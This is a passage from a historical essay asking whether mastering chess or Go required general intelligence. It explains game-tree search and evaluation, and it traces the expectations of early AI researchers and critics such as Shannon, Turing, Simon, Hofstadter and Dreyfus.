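# Did mastering chess or Go require general intelligence?

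## What are chess and Go to a computer, and what was expected of them?

Computer scientists have used the two-player board games chess and Go as tests of machine intelligence. Both games take people years to play well, their rules are exact, and a match against a champion has a clear result. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected that a program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Two programs that could not hold a conversation later beat top players. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

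### The game as a tree

Chess and Go involve no chance, and both players see the whole board. In any position, the rules determine which moves are legal. Each legal move leads to a new position with its own legal moves, and so on until the game ends. All the move sequences that can follow from a position form its game tree. The tree's branching factor is the number of legal moves in a typical position.

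A computer could in principle play chess perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to its end, marking each end as a win, a draw or a loss, and working backward to choose its moves. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) concluded that every chess position is already won for White, won for Black or drawn, although nobody has a practical way to find out which. Chess therefore doesn't require a mind if calculation is unlimited. Hofstadter's forecast makes sense only as a claim about machines of realistic speed.

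A realistic machine has to stop partway down the tree and guess. Tree search is the part of the program that examines possible continuations in order to choose a move, and the evaluation function is the rule that gives each position at the stopping point a number estimating who is winning. Shannon offered a crude example for chess. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The function subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and takes White's total minus Black's. If White is a rook ahead but Black has two extra pawns and ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 2 − 1, or +2 for White. (He also gave the king a value of 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else.)

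A toy position shows how the two parts work together. Suppose White is to move, each side always has two legal moves, and the program looks three single moves ahead, first White's, then Black's, then White's again. The evaluation function scores each of the eight end positions, with positive numbers good for White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Scores after White's two possible next moves | Best that White can get |
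|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +4, +3 | +4 |
| A | A2 | −6, −5 | −5 |
| B | B1 | +1, 0 | +1 |
| B | B2 | +2, −3 | +2 |

The program works from right to left. At the last step White picks the higher score of each pair, which gives the final column. One step earlier Black picks the reply that is worst for White, so move A is worth −5 and move B is worth +1. White therefore plays B. The best score in the tree, +4, comes after move A, but White reaches it only if Black blunders. For example, A could be a move that grabs a pawn, and A2 the reply that traps White's queen.

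Programmers call this procedure minimax, and they found early on that it wastes effort. Suppose the program first scores move B's reply B1, which is worth +1. It then turns to B2 and finds a +2. Black would choose B1 instead, so the program can skip the −3 beside it. Next it scores move A's reply A2, which is worth −5. Move A can now be worth no more than −5, which is worse than B's +1, so the program skips A1. It has scored five of the eight positions and reached the same answer. The saving grows quickly with the size of the tree. In a tree with a million end positions, the program needs to score only about a thousand in the best case, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. It can then look twice as far ahead for the same effort.

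Search and evaluation each make up for the other's weaknesses. Midway through an exchange of queens, White is a queen ahead for one move, and a program that evaluated the position at that point would badly misjudge it. Searching a little further corrects the error. But search alone never gets near the end of the game, so the program still has to evaluate the positions where it stops.

### How large the two games are

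A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, according to Plaat. (Shannon used about 30 for chess, based on a count of legal moves in master games.) The gap widens with each move. Three single moves ahead, chess has about 43,000 lines of play and Go has 15.6 million. Six moves ahead, chess has 1.8 billion and Go has 244 trillion.

Writers quote two kinds of figure for the size of a game and often confuse them. One is the number of positions, or arrangements of the board. The other is the number of games, or sequences of moves, which is far larger because many sequences pass through the same position. Plaat illustrates the difference with tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 legal positions but up to 362,880 orders in which the players can fill its nine squares.

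Shannon's 10^120, a famous number in computer chess, is an estimate of the number of possible games. He estimated that one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities and that a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves. *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) describes the result as an estimated lower bound. Shannon added that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The division comes to about 10^106 years.

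Chess has far fewer possible positions than Go. Shannon estimated roughly 10^43, and Plaat gives 10^47. The computer scientist John Tromp told the technology site Motherboard that nobody yet knew even the order of magnitude.

The figure often given for Go, 10^170, is the approximate number of legal positions. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172, but only about one in a hundred of those is legal. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, Tromp determined the exact number of legal positions on 20 January 2016.

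Go has more than 10^120 times as many positions as chess. Shannon's arithmetic, with 250 moves available at each turn, gives about 10^192 possible Go games, even assuming that a Go game is as short as a chess game, when in fact it is longer. The figure of 10^120 for chess counts games and the figure of 10^170 for Go counts positions, so their ratio of 10^50 doesn't measure how much larger Go is.

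Size matters less than it might seem from these numbers, because nobody can search either game to the end. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on Go programs, thought the bigger obstacle was the evaluation function, which estimates who is ahead (*Go-bot, go*). In chess, adding up the pieces and their placement already gives a decent estimate. In Go, a single stone is worth very little, and the estimate depends on which groups of stones will survive and which will be captured, perhaps a hundred moves later. Nobody had managed to write that judgement down as a quick rule.

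The number of positions in a game does not seem to decide how difficult it is for a machine. By one estimate, Go on a small board of 9 by 9 lines has about 10^38 positions, fewer than the 10^45 for chess. Yet in 2014 chess programs were well beyond any human, while Go programs only matched the best professionals on the small board and played like strong amateurs on the full board. The comparison is imperfect because programmers had put decades of work into chess.

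### General and narrow

Hofstadter's forecast depends on what "general intelligence" means. Here it means the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A narrow system performs well at one task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot do others. Deep Blue is the standard example. The computer scientist Ernest Davis remarked in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could produce superb moves but could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

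Researchers do not agree on a definition of general intelligence. Plaat describes an artificial version as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but concedes that the term is even less well defined than "artificial intelligence". He also points out that people are specialists too, and very few are equally good at everything. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), asks for more in *From games to biology and beyond*. He requires an understanding of the physical world and enough originality to invent a game as deep as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found new strategies within it.

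Deep Blue and AlphaGo fail every one of these tests, so this disagreement does not affect how they are classified, but it matters for programs with some breadth. Schaeffer and his co-authors describe a yearly competition in which programs receive only the rules of an unfamiliar game and must then play it. They thought that a program able to learn any game well would be a big step toward a general-purpose learner. Such a program would still be narrow by the definition above, since board games are a small family of tasks, but someone who thinks of generality as a matter of degree could fairly call it more general than Deep Blue.

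### Four different expectations

People expected several things of a champion program, often without distinguishing them. Hofstadter's forecast is an example of the requirement claim, that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the best humans at the game. This is the easiest expectation to refute, because one champion program without general intelligence is enough. Davis thought the question was settled even before Deep Blue's victory, when Kasparov had just beaten the machine, because it could already beat almost everyone else.

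The insight claim is that building a champion program would reveal how thinking works. The best-known expression of this claim comes from the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod, who in 1965 called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to learn about heredity in general.

Shannon had a more practical hope, that a good chess program might "act as a wedge" for other problems, such as routing telephone calls and translating between languages. This is the method claim, which holds that techniques that master the game will carry over to other important problems.

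The power claim is that mastering the game would bring, or signal, the power to transform economies, war or society. Lee Sedol made a version of this claim in a statement that DeepMind published with Hassabis's essay, where he called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" that showed humanity how the world was about to change.

These claims need different evidence, and one can be false while another is true. Shannon distinguished two of them in his paper. He was hopeful about the method claim, but he advised against designing a chess program "in our own image" and wanted it to rely more on raw calculation than people do. A program built that way could win without teaching us anything about human thought.

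Hofstadter came to see Deep Blue this way. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him granting that the machine plays very good chess and asking, "so what?" He had learned nothing from it about how people play, or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He gave up both the claim that chess requires general intelligence and the claim that a chess program would teach us about human thinking. The second could have been true without the first, because a narrow program could have won by methods that resembled human thinking, and psychologists would have learned a good deal from it.

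The method claim can hold even if the other two fail. Hassabis points to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical statements by combining a language model with the learning and search techniques of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Together with a second program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis has an obvious interest in this account, since his company built all of these programs. But even by his account, the techniques spread without producing general programs, and he calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized".

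As for power, a generally intelligent chess champion might have been too slow or too expensive to change anything, and a narrow system can change a great deal if its one task is valuable enough, which winning at chess is not. Evidence for the power claim therefore has to come from what companies, armies and governments managed to do afterwards. Even if a transformation followed, it would be unclear whether the game-playing program had helped to cause it or had only come shortly before it.

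## What did early AI researchers expect a chess machine to show?

The first people to write about chess programs had modest goals for how well they would play. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener added a short note on chess machines to his book *Cybernetics*, promising only chess that would not be ridiculous. In 1950 Shannon aimed for "a tolerably good game", perhaps comparable to that of a good human player. Neither tried to work out what it would take to beat the best player in the world, which is the subject of the requirement claim, and both had other reasons to be interested in chess.

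### A practice problem for harder ones

Shannon granted that chess programming was perhaps "of no practical importance", but he valued it as a way to develop eight other kinds of machine. These would route telephone calls, translate between languages, design electrical filters, design relay circuits, manipulate mathematical symbols, make logical deductions, orchestrate a melody, and make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He thought all of them were possible in the immediate future, and that several already deserved serious consideration on economic grounds.

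Shannon argued that the methods used for chess would carry over to problems such as filter design because they have the same structure. Computers in 1950 mostly did arithmetic, applying a fixed procedure to numbers to get a result that was either right or wrong. A chess program works on positions instead of numbers. It needs general principles, some trial and error and something like judgement, and its moves range from very good to very bad. Designing a filter is similar, since an engineer would be satisfied with a machine that designed good filters even if it sometimes missed the best one.

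Shannon thought chess was the best problem to start with partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined. Some of the problems he hoped chess would help solve, such as translation, have no list of legal moves and no clear goal like checkmate, which weakens his argument.

Dietrich Prinz had the same hope. He learned to program the Ferranti Mark I computer at seminars that Alan Turing helped to teach in Manchester, and he wrote a program for it that solved chess problems in which White forces mate in two moves. The program tried every possibility, several thousand in a typical problem, and was considerably slower than a person. Prinz nevertheless presented it in a 1952 article as a hint of how computers might treat "structural or logistic problems" in other fields.

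Mikhail Botvinnik, a Soviet electrical engineer who held the world chess title for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, later worked on a program meant to choose moves the way a master does. He hoped its methods would also help with planning an economy, and the English edition of his book on the subject, published in 1970, is titled *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning*. Because the Soviet government planned its economy centrally, his claim about the program's methods came close to a claim about how much such a machine could do.

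By the mid-1960s there was some evidence that the methods used in chess programs would work on other problems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, pointed out in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (1964) that a chess program keeps its knowledge of chess in a few replaceable parts, such as the rules that suggest plausible moves and the evaluation function. The search that uses those parts is general, and programs that played checkers or proved theorems used similar schemes. But checkers and theorem-proving also have exact rules and a definite goal, so this didn't show that the methods would work on translation or economic planning.

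Wiener had a different use for game-playing machines. According to Newell and Simon, he came back to them again and again in his writings and talks. His examples shifted from chess to checkers, because Arthur Samuel's checkers program was remarkably effective and improved with experience. He wanted to establish that machines had intellectual power, and then to argue from this about what they might do to society. This is an early relative of the power claim. It did not depend on a machine becoming champion at anything, since a program that learned to play checkers well was already enough for his purpose. (The account of his motives is second-hand, but it comes from contemporaries who were writing for a volume in his honour.)

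### Would a chess machine be thinking?

Historians most often quote another of Shannon's reasons for choosing chess. He wrote that people generally consider skilful chess to require "thinking", so a machine that played skilfully would force us either to admit that thinking can be mechanized or to restrict our concept of thinking further.

Shannon was reporting the common opinion that skilful chess requires thinking, rather than asserting it himself, and he showed how a chess machine would challenge it. If skilful chess requires thinking and a machine plays skilful chess, then the machine thinks. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that chess did not require thinking after all. Shannon did not say which response people should choose. Later writers called the second response the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

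The historian Nathan Ensmenger writes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that Shannon, like many of his contemporaries, took mastery of chess as a sign of more general intelligence, so that a computer able to play would be intelligent or at least closely imitate intelligence. That may be true of his contemporaries, but Shannon explicitly left open the possibility that people would see a machine play well and decide that it wasn't thinking. "Thinking" is also a weaker word than "general intelligence", since a machine could think about chess and nothing else.

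Shannon also knew that some chess needs very little thought. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a device that played the ending of king and rook against a lone king, and it forced checkmate whatever its opponent did. Shannon considered this a relatively simple problem because one can write explicit rules for it.

Around the end of 1945, Turing finished designing an electronic computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. According to a timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, he suggested in that report that computers would "play very good chess". He reasoned that chess requires intelligence, so a machine that merely carried out its instructions would play badly, but that a machine could be made to show intelligence if its designers accepted an occasional serious mistake.

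Turing wrote, in effect, that good chess requires intelligence, by which he seems to have meant the ability to make a sensible guess that could be wrong. His argument doesn't require the machine to be good at anything else.

Alan Turing explicitly separated chess from other questions about machines in his 1953 essay "Chess", which the philosopher Jack Copeland reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004). Turing listed several things people might mean when they ask whether a machine could play chess. It might make random legal moves, solve set problems, play a reasonably good game, or improve from game to game by learning from experience. He then added two questions that he described as "unconnected with chess": whether a machine could answer questions so well that nobody could tell its answers from a person's, and whether a machine could have feelings.

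Turing's answers differ too. He said that machines could certainly follow the rules and solve set problems. They could also play a reasonable game, although a higher standard of play would need a more complex machine and perhaps a more ingenious designer. He believed that machines could learn to play better and could converse like a person, but he knew of no really convincing argument for either. He said he would never know whether a machine had feelings. He called chess and conversation unconnected, which suggests he did not think that achieving strong chess meant achieving humanlike conversation, or the reverse.

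The essay doesn't completely settle the matter, because Turing examined in detail whether a machine could play a reasonable game, not whether it could beat a champion. But he did discuss how a program might outplay its programmer. He compared the belief that this is impossible to the belief that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself, and thought both were untrue. He wrote that speed alone might be enough, since a fast machine could follow the analysis further than a person could in the same time. This explanation of superhuman play doesn't involve general intelligence.

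Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In the sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, then for a sum, then whether the other party plays chess, and then sets a small chess problem with a king and rook against a lone king. The test is hard because of the range of its questions. Torres's device could already play that chess ending in 1914, so it might have solved the problem, but it could not have responded to the request for a sonnet.

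Near the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing suggested that researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or by giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English. He did not know which was right and thought both should be tried. Turing thus treated chess as a possible starting point for work on machine intelligence, and did not say that this work had to be finished before a machine could play well.

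### Chess as a way to study the mind

Turing also hoped to learn something about people. He based the rules in his 1953 essay on an "introspective analysis" of his own thinking while he played, with considerable simplifications. His imaginary machine looks at every move it could make and every reply. It then follows only the most important lines, such as captures and recaptures, until none are left. Finally, it adds up the pieces on each side and divides White's total by Black's.

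Turing turned a human habit into a rule by dividing White's material by Black's. Suppose White has 6 points of material and Black has 4, and each side then gives up a piece worth 3. White's lead stays at 2 points, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 3, so a program that uses the ratio favors trading pieces when it is ahead, as players generally do. No computer could yet run these rules, so Turing worked out the moves on paper in a game against a weak player.

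Copeland, commenting on the essay, says that Turing expected chess programming to contribute to the study of human thought. That is the insight claim, and Newell and Simon, together with the programmer Cliff Shaw, gave it its most quoted form. In 1958 the three published *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, a paper on their own chess program. They called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger credits these words to an article that Simon wrote with William Chase in 1973, but they were by then fifteen years old.)

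Newell, Shaw and Simon qualified the second quotation, which taken alone looks like a confident statement that a chess champion would have to resemble a human mind. In the same passage, they considered that somebody might find a trick, a device that differed from human thought as a wheel differs from a leg but was very effective in its own way. It could play excellent chess and still teach us nothing about how people think. They thought such a device would be worth having, but they saw no sign of one.

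Early AI researchers did not think playing chess well required general intelligence, since they could describe a strong chess machine that worked without anything like human thought. They thought a chess machine would give insight into human thinking only if it won by methods like ours, and they expected the first successful machine to do so.

Early AI researchers' expectations for a chess machine were reasonable in 1958. An early program that searched every line just four single moves deep had to consider about a million positions, which people don't do. The alternative was to search selectively, using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing the best answer.

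A program for finding checkmates showed how much a good heuristic could reduce the search. It first tried the moves that left the opponent with the fewest replies, because a player can usually force mate only when the opponent has little choice. This also kept the search tree narrow. In a position from a real game, the program found a mating combination eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches.

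In their 1964 paper Newell and Simon compared programs with people more carefully. They drew on the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move, and they analysed a tape recording of a player doing the same. The results were mixed:

- People search very little. Newell and Simon found no evidence that a player considers more than a hundred positions in up to fifteen minutes of analysis. Players may not mention everything they look at, but the authors thought that the true number could be at most twice as high. The programs of the time examined between about 50 and about 800,000.
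- People and programs both follow lines of play and evaluate the position at the end of each line. But a person's evaluation often mentions a single advantage, such as an open file, whereas most programs added up many factors.
- People use broad ideas such as "control of the center". Newell and Simon admitted that work on chess programs had not shed much new light on these.
- De Groot had failed to separate strong players from weak ones by counting how many positions they examined. He succeeded by showing them a position for a few seconds and asking them to reproduce it, which grandmasters could do perfectly.

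The last result suggested that much of chess skill lies in how players see the board, which was awkward for anyone who hoped to learn about that skill from search programs. Newell and Simon wrote that programs searching thousands or tens of thousands of positions were almost certainly working quite differently from humans, and that more selective programs might be more relevant. By that standard, how a program searches matters more than whether it wins, and a psychologist would learn little from a champion program that won by examining enormous numbers of positions.

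Kronrod's comparison of chess with the fruit fly came a year later and was much looser. He had to justify using expensive time on an M-20 computer at a physics institute in Moscow to play correspondence chess. Ensmenger says it isn't entirely clear what Kronrod meant. Most researchers who repeated the phrase meant that chess, like the fly, was a simple system in which to study more complicated ones. That could be an insight claim, if the complicated system is the human mind, or a method claim, if it is some other hard problem for computers. Neither reading makes it a requirement claim, since geneticists never thought that a fly contained everything there was to know about biology.

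### The ten-year forecast

Unlike these statements, the prediction that made chess famous as a test of AI had a deadline. Simon made it on 14 November 1957 in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to improve organizations' decisions. He and Newell had prepared the address together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

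They argued that existing methods worked on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with known procedures, but that most executive decisions are not like this. Some are expressed in words rather than numbers, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Some have a vague goal, such as running a good school system. For many others, nobody has a practical procedure for computing the answer. They believed that researchers had begun to understand how people solve such problems and to program computers to do the same.

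Long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) give their evidence and the forecast. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs had learned to tell two letters apart, designed small electric motors or played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few. He then predicted that within ten years:

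1. a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

He added that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

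Simon and Newell thought steady progress in one kind of programming would produce all the results they predicted, and eventually general ability as well. The text doesn't support the conclusion that they expected a chess champion to be a generally intelligent machine. They put the chess title within ten years, but gave no date for matching the whole range of human thought. They also listed chess alongside theorems and music as separate achievements. If they had believed that a champion needed general intelligence, the first prediction would have made the next two almost redundant. The statement about psychology is a form of the insight claim, and the other statements rest on the method claim.

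Chess resembles an executive's decision in that nobody can compute the best answer, but differs in that its moves are easy to represent in a computer and nobody disputes what counts as winning. So even if a program had become champion by 1967, that would have been weak evidence that computers could soon set school policy.

No computer came close by the 1967 deadline. In 1964, Newell and Simon judged that a program built at MIT was probably the best so far. It had occasionally done well against quite good players who gave it a large handicap, such as playing without their queen. Deep Blue won in 1997, thirty years after the deadline, and as Conversable Economist points out, it needed vastly more powerful computers than anyone had in 1957.

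Simon later defended his predictions. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at SUNY Buffalo, wrote to ask him for the source of the one about chess. Their exchange is recorded in Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. Simon replied that the four predictions had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology", and that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons. This is hard to reconcile with the chess prediction, which gave ten years for something that took forty. He may have cared more about the direction than the date, but he didn't explain.

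Simon also wrote that the predictions "had nothing to do with the Turing Test". This fits the reading above, that the chess title was one achievement among several and never a stand-in for general intelligence. But the remark needs some caution as evidence about 1957, because by 1998 Deep Blue had already shown that a program could be a chess champion and still be narrow, and Simon had good reason to separate his forecast from larger claims.

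### Hofstadter, and how many agreed with him

In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Unlike the earlier forecasts, his ruled out both Turing's route to superhuman play through speed and the trick that Newell, Shaw and Simon had thought conceivable. His reasons concerned the ability to step back from a task and look at it from outside.

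Even so, the passage Davis quotes is labelled "Speculation", and Hofstadter introduced the list it belongs to by saying that these were his personal opinions and might change as he learned more. The prediction wasn't the common view of the field either. Davis, a computer scientist, recalled that it had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledged that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

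Of the ten people discussed here (Turing, Wiener, Shannon, Prinz, Newell, Shaw, Simon, Kronrod, Botvinnik and Hofstadter), only Hofstadter clearly claimed that mastering chess required general intelligence. Shannon came near it when he reported what people generally believed about chess and thinking, and Turing when he wrote that good chess takes intelligence, but neither said that the intelligence had to be general. Newell, Shaw and Simon explicitly allowed that a strong machine might not think like a person. Most of the ten hedged on at least one important point. The boldest statement without a real hedge set a ten-year deadline for a computer to win, but didn't specify what kind of machine it would be.

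Ten well-known authors are not a survey of the field, and people outside it may well have believed something stronger. Ensmenger describes a tradition, much older than computers, of treating chess skill as a sign of general intelligence. The claim that mastering chess requires general intelligence probably came to be seen as the view of early AI partly because of that tradition, and partly because people often quote the line about "the core of human intellectual endeavor" without the comparison to the wheel and the leg that follows it.

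## Why did strong chess seem to need general intelligence?

Hofstadter defended his forecast in a few lines, and Shannon only reported that people thought skilful chess required thinking. Neither wrote out a full argument that a chess champion must be generally intelligent, but it would go roughly like this:

1. People play chess by thinking.
2. The best players are exceptional thinkers in general, and not only at the chessboard.
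3. No machine can calculate every line of play to the end, because there are far too many.
4. The only other way to play at the highest level is the way people do it.
5. So a machine that beats the best players must think as they do, which means that it must have general intelligence.

The third statement is true, but the fourth is false, because a machine could also play by calculating part of the game tree and estimating the rest. Shannon and Turing had both described this method, and every chess program used it. People who accepted the fourth statement knew about these programs but expected them to stop improving below the level of the best humans. They thought that choosing which lines to follow and judging the resulting positions took a kind of understanding that only people had.

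The same reasoning would wrongly imply that a calculator has to think like a person to multiply two twenty-digit numbers. People do this by thinking, and very few can do it in their heads. No machine can look up the answer, because a table of all such products would have about 10^40 entries. But a calculator follows a short procedure that needs neither a table nor any understanding of numbers. Everyone knew a procedure for multiplication, but in the 1970s nobody had one that produced master-level chess. The fourth statement was a guess based on the failure to find another way, and it was fairly reasonable at the time.

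### What masters see on the board

Research on human players made the guess look more plausible. De Groot had players think aloud, mainly to describe what happens in a player's mind before a decision and to infer why, as he explained in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978). The masters did not search more than the weaker players. Chase and Simon summarized his results in *Perception in Chess* (1973), writing that masters came up with the right moves to think about, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones.

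His memory test did separate masters from weaker players. After looking at a position for five seconds or less, masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares, and players below master level did much worse.

William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The master was apparently Hans Berliner, whom they thanked for his "masterful performance as a subject" and who later built a strong chess machine. They used middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces and endgame positions with 12 to 15, all taken from published games. They also made random positions by scattering the pieces from real ones across the board.

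Each player looked at a position for five seconds. Then a partition hid it, and the player tried to rebuild it on an empty board. After a mistake, the player took another five-second look and started again, until the position was right. The exception was the random boards, which were too hard to finish. In a follow-up, the players got one look at each of nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles. The table shows what they got right after the first look.

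| Player | Middle-game positions, pieces correct | Endgame positions, pieces correct | Puzzle-book positions, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 8 | 81% |
| Good amateur | about 8 | about 7 | 49% |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 4 | 33% |

On the random boards, playing strength made no difference. All three players did worse there than the beginner had done on real positions.

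Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered pieces in groups, which they called chunks, and did not have an unusually large memory. They assumed that everyone can hold only about five items in mind at once, so if a master remembers 20 or more pieces, each item must stand for four or five of them. For example, a master sees a castled king behind its pawns as one thing, while a beginner sees several. A random board contains few familiar groups, so the master loses the advantage.

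The master recognized four of the nine puzzle-book positions, each within a second, but he recalled them hardly better than the five he did not recognize (83% against 79%). This suggests that his advantage came from knowing the patterns, not from remembering a particular game. Psychologists usually estimate that a master has stored some 50,000 of these patterns, or chunks.

The 1973 study tested only one player at each level, which is weak evidence, and a later paper, *Expert Chess Memory*, describes it as little more than exploratory. New experiments in that paper gave results that correlated highly with the old ones, although the masters used much larger chunks. According to *Expert Memory*, researchers have found the same advantage among experts in other fields, including Go. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports a small correction, that experts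 do remember random material from their own field better than other people, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

### From patterns to a forecast

Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and chess champion, used findings like these to argue that programs would never reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognize abstract concepts. Strong players recognize what kind of position they are in and what kind of plan it calls for, so they know which moves to look at. Programs had no such concepts and made up for it by examining huge numbers of continuations. Hearst's argument persuaded his friend Hofstadter.

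The record of chess programs seemed to support Hearst's view. *Man and machine* (Hearst, 1977) opened by quoting Simon's ten-year forecast from 1957 and a 1975 remark by the psychologist Earl Hunt, who called the programs of the day "trivial opponents for master players".

But de Groot's result supports Hearst less than it appears to. It showed that differences in search do not explain why some people play better than others. Those people all searched very little, so the result could not show how well a player would do after examining millions of positions.

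The random boards raised a separate problem for Hofstadter's conclusion. Hearst described a general ability to perceive patterns, but the master's ability was hardly general, since it disappeared when the pieces were scattered. Chase and Simon attributed it to years of constant practice at chess. So even if Hearst had been right that a champion program must recognize positions as masters do, the program could have learned only the patterns of chess and remained a narrow system.

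Programmers disagreed about how to use the psychology of chess players. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, those at Carnegie who wanted to imitate human play treated de Groot's book as a bible. Their programs looked further ahead than others but considered fewer moves at each step.

In 1973, the year Chase and Simon published their experiment, David Slate and Larry Atkin made the opposite choice. They gave up selective search in their Northwestern University chess program and had it examine every legal move to a certain depth. The idea came partly from Peter Frey, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Peter W. Frey*. Frey had studied the same questions as Hearst and edited the book in which Hearst's chapter appeared, but he thought brute force was the better way to build a strong program.

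### Dreyfus and the program that beat him

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, also believed that strong chess required human ways of thinking. He argued in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that no program on a digital computer could have what was needed, whereas Hofstadter thought one eventually could.

Dreyfus argued that a chess program cannot follow every line of play, and that any rule for leaving lines out will sometimes discard the best one. He argued that a human player has a vague awareness of the whole board, which draws attention to a weak point or an opportunity without the player going through the pieces one by one. The player then works out particular moves. Dreyfus called this awareness "fringe consciousness" and thought that no set of rules could supply it.

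He divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought computers could handle two of them. He considered checkers simple enough to calculate, at least well enough to win. He placed chess and Go in an area where significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that our impression of how we think does not tell us how a machine must work to get the same result, or even much about our own brains. This directly contradicts the fourth statement in the argument above.

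Papert also thought Dreyfus was holding machines to a standard that no person meets. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on a horse race might ignore a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. Papert agreed that such a machine will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but pointed out that any person will also sometimes do worse than some other person. In chess, likewise, a program that sometimes misses the best move can still win if its opponent misses it more often.

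Papert's best example was checkers. Everything Dreyfus said about the subtlety of human chess seemed equally true of human checkers, yet Arthur Samuel's program played checkers well with a very simple method that made no attempt to copy human thinking. Dreyfus needed a deep difference between the games, but Papert could find only a difference in size. He took 7 legal moves as typical for checkers and 30 for chess. Looking six single moves ahead in chess then means examining about 730 million lines, while looking ten ahead in checkers means about 280 million. A machine that can look six moves ahead in chess can therefore look ten ahead in checkers, and if ten is enough to play checkers well, it isn't obvious why six should be hopeless for chess.

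Papert also complained that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. If each turn offers 30 possible moves, a million times the capacity lets a program search only about four single moves further ahead, or about eight if it skips irrelevant lines as efficiently as possible. Nobody in 1968 could have said whether that would be enough to beat a master, although Dreyfus had claimed to know.

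By then Dreyfus had lost a game to a computer. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt and Donald Eastlake had developed at MIT, and it beat him easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under a line from Dreyfus's 1965 report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the line described existing programs and was not a prediction.

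Dreyfus had a point about that sentence. But the same report predicted no significant progress in chess on digital computers, and Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as significant progress. If Dreyfus said no, because the program was not world champion and did not think like a person, then he was only denying that machines would be superhuman, a much weaker claim than he had seemed to make. If he said yes, his way of finding the limits of computers had already failed once.

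Dreyfus's game against Mac Hack was weak evidence about whether a program could beat champions, because Dreyfus was not a strong player. Papert called the story a debating point that he couldn't resist. Mac Hack did show that a program without fringe consciousness could play respectable tournament chess, so any limit on such programs was higher than Dreyfus had suggested. About forty years after Shannon's proposal, Scientific American's *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* reported that machines had beaten novices, then masters and then grandmasters, and asked whether Kasparov would be next.

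### Are the best players exceptional thinkers?

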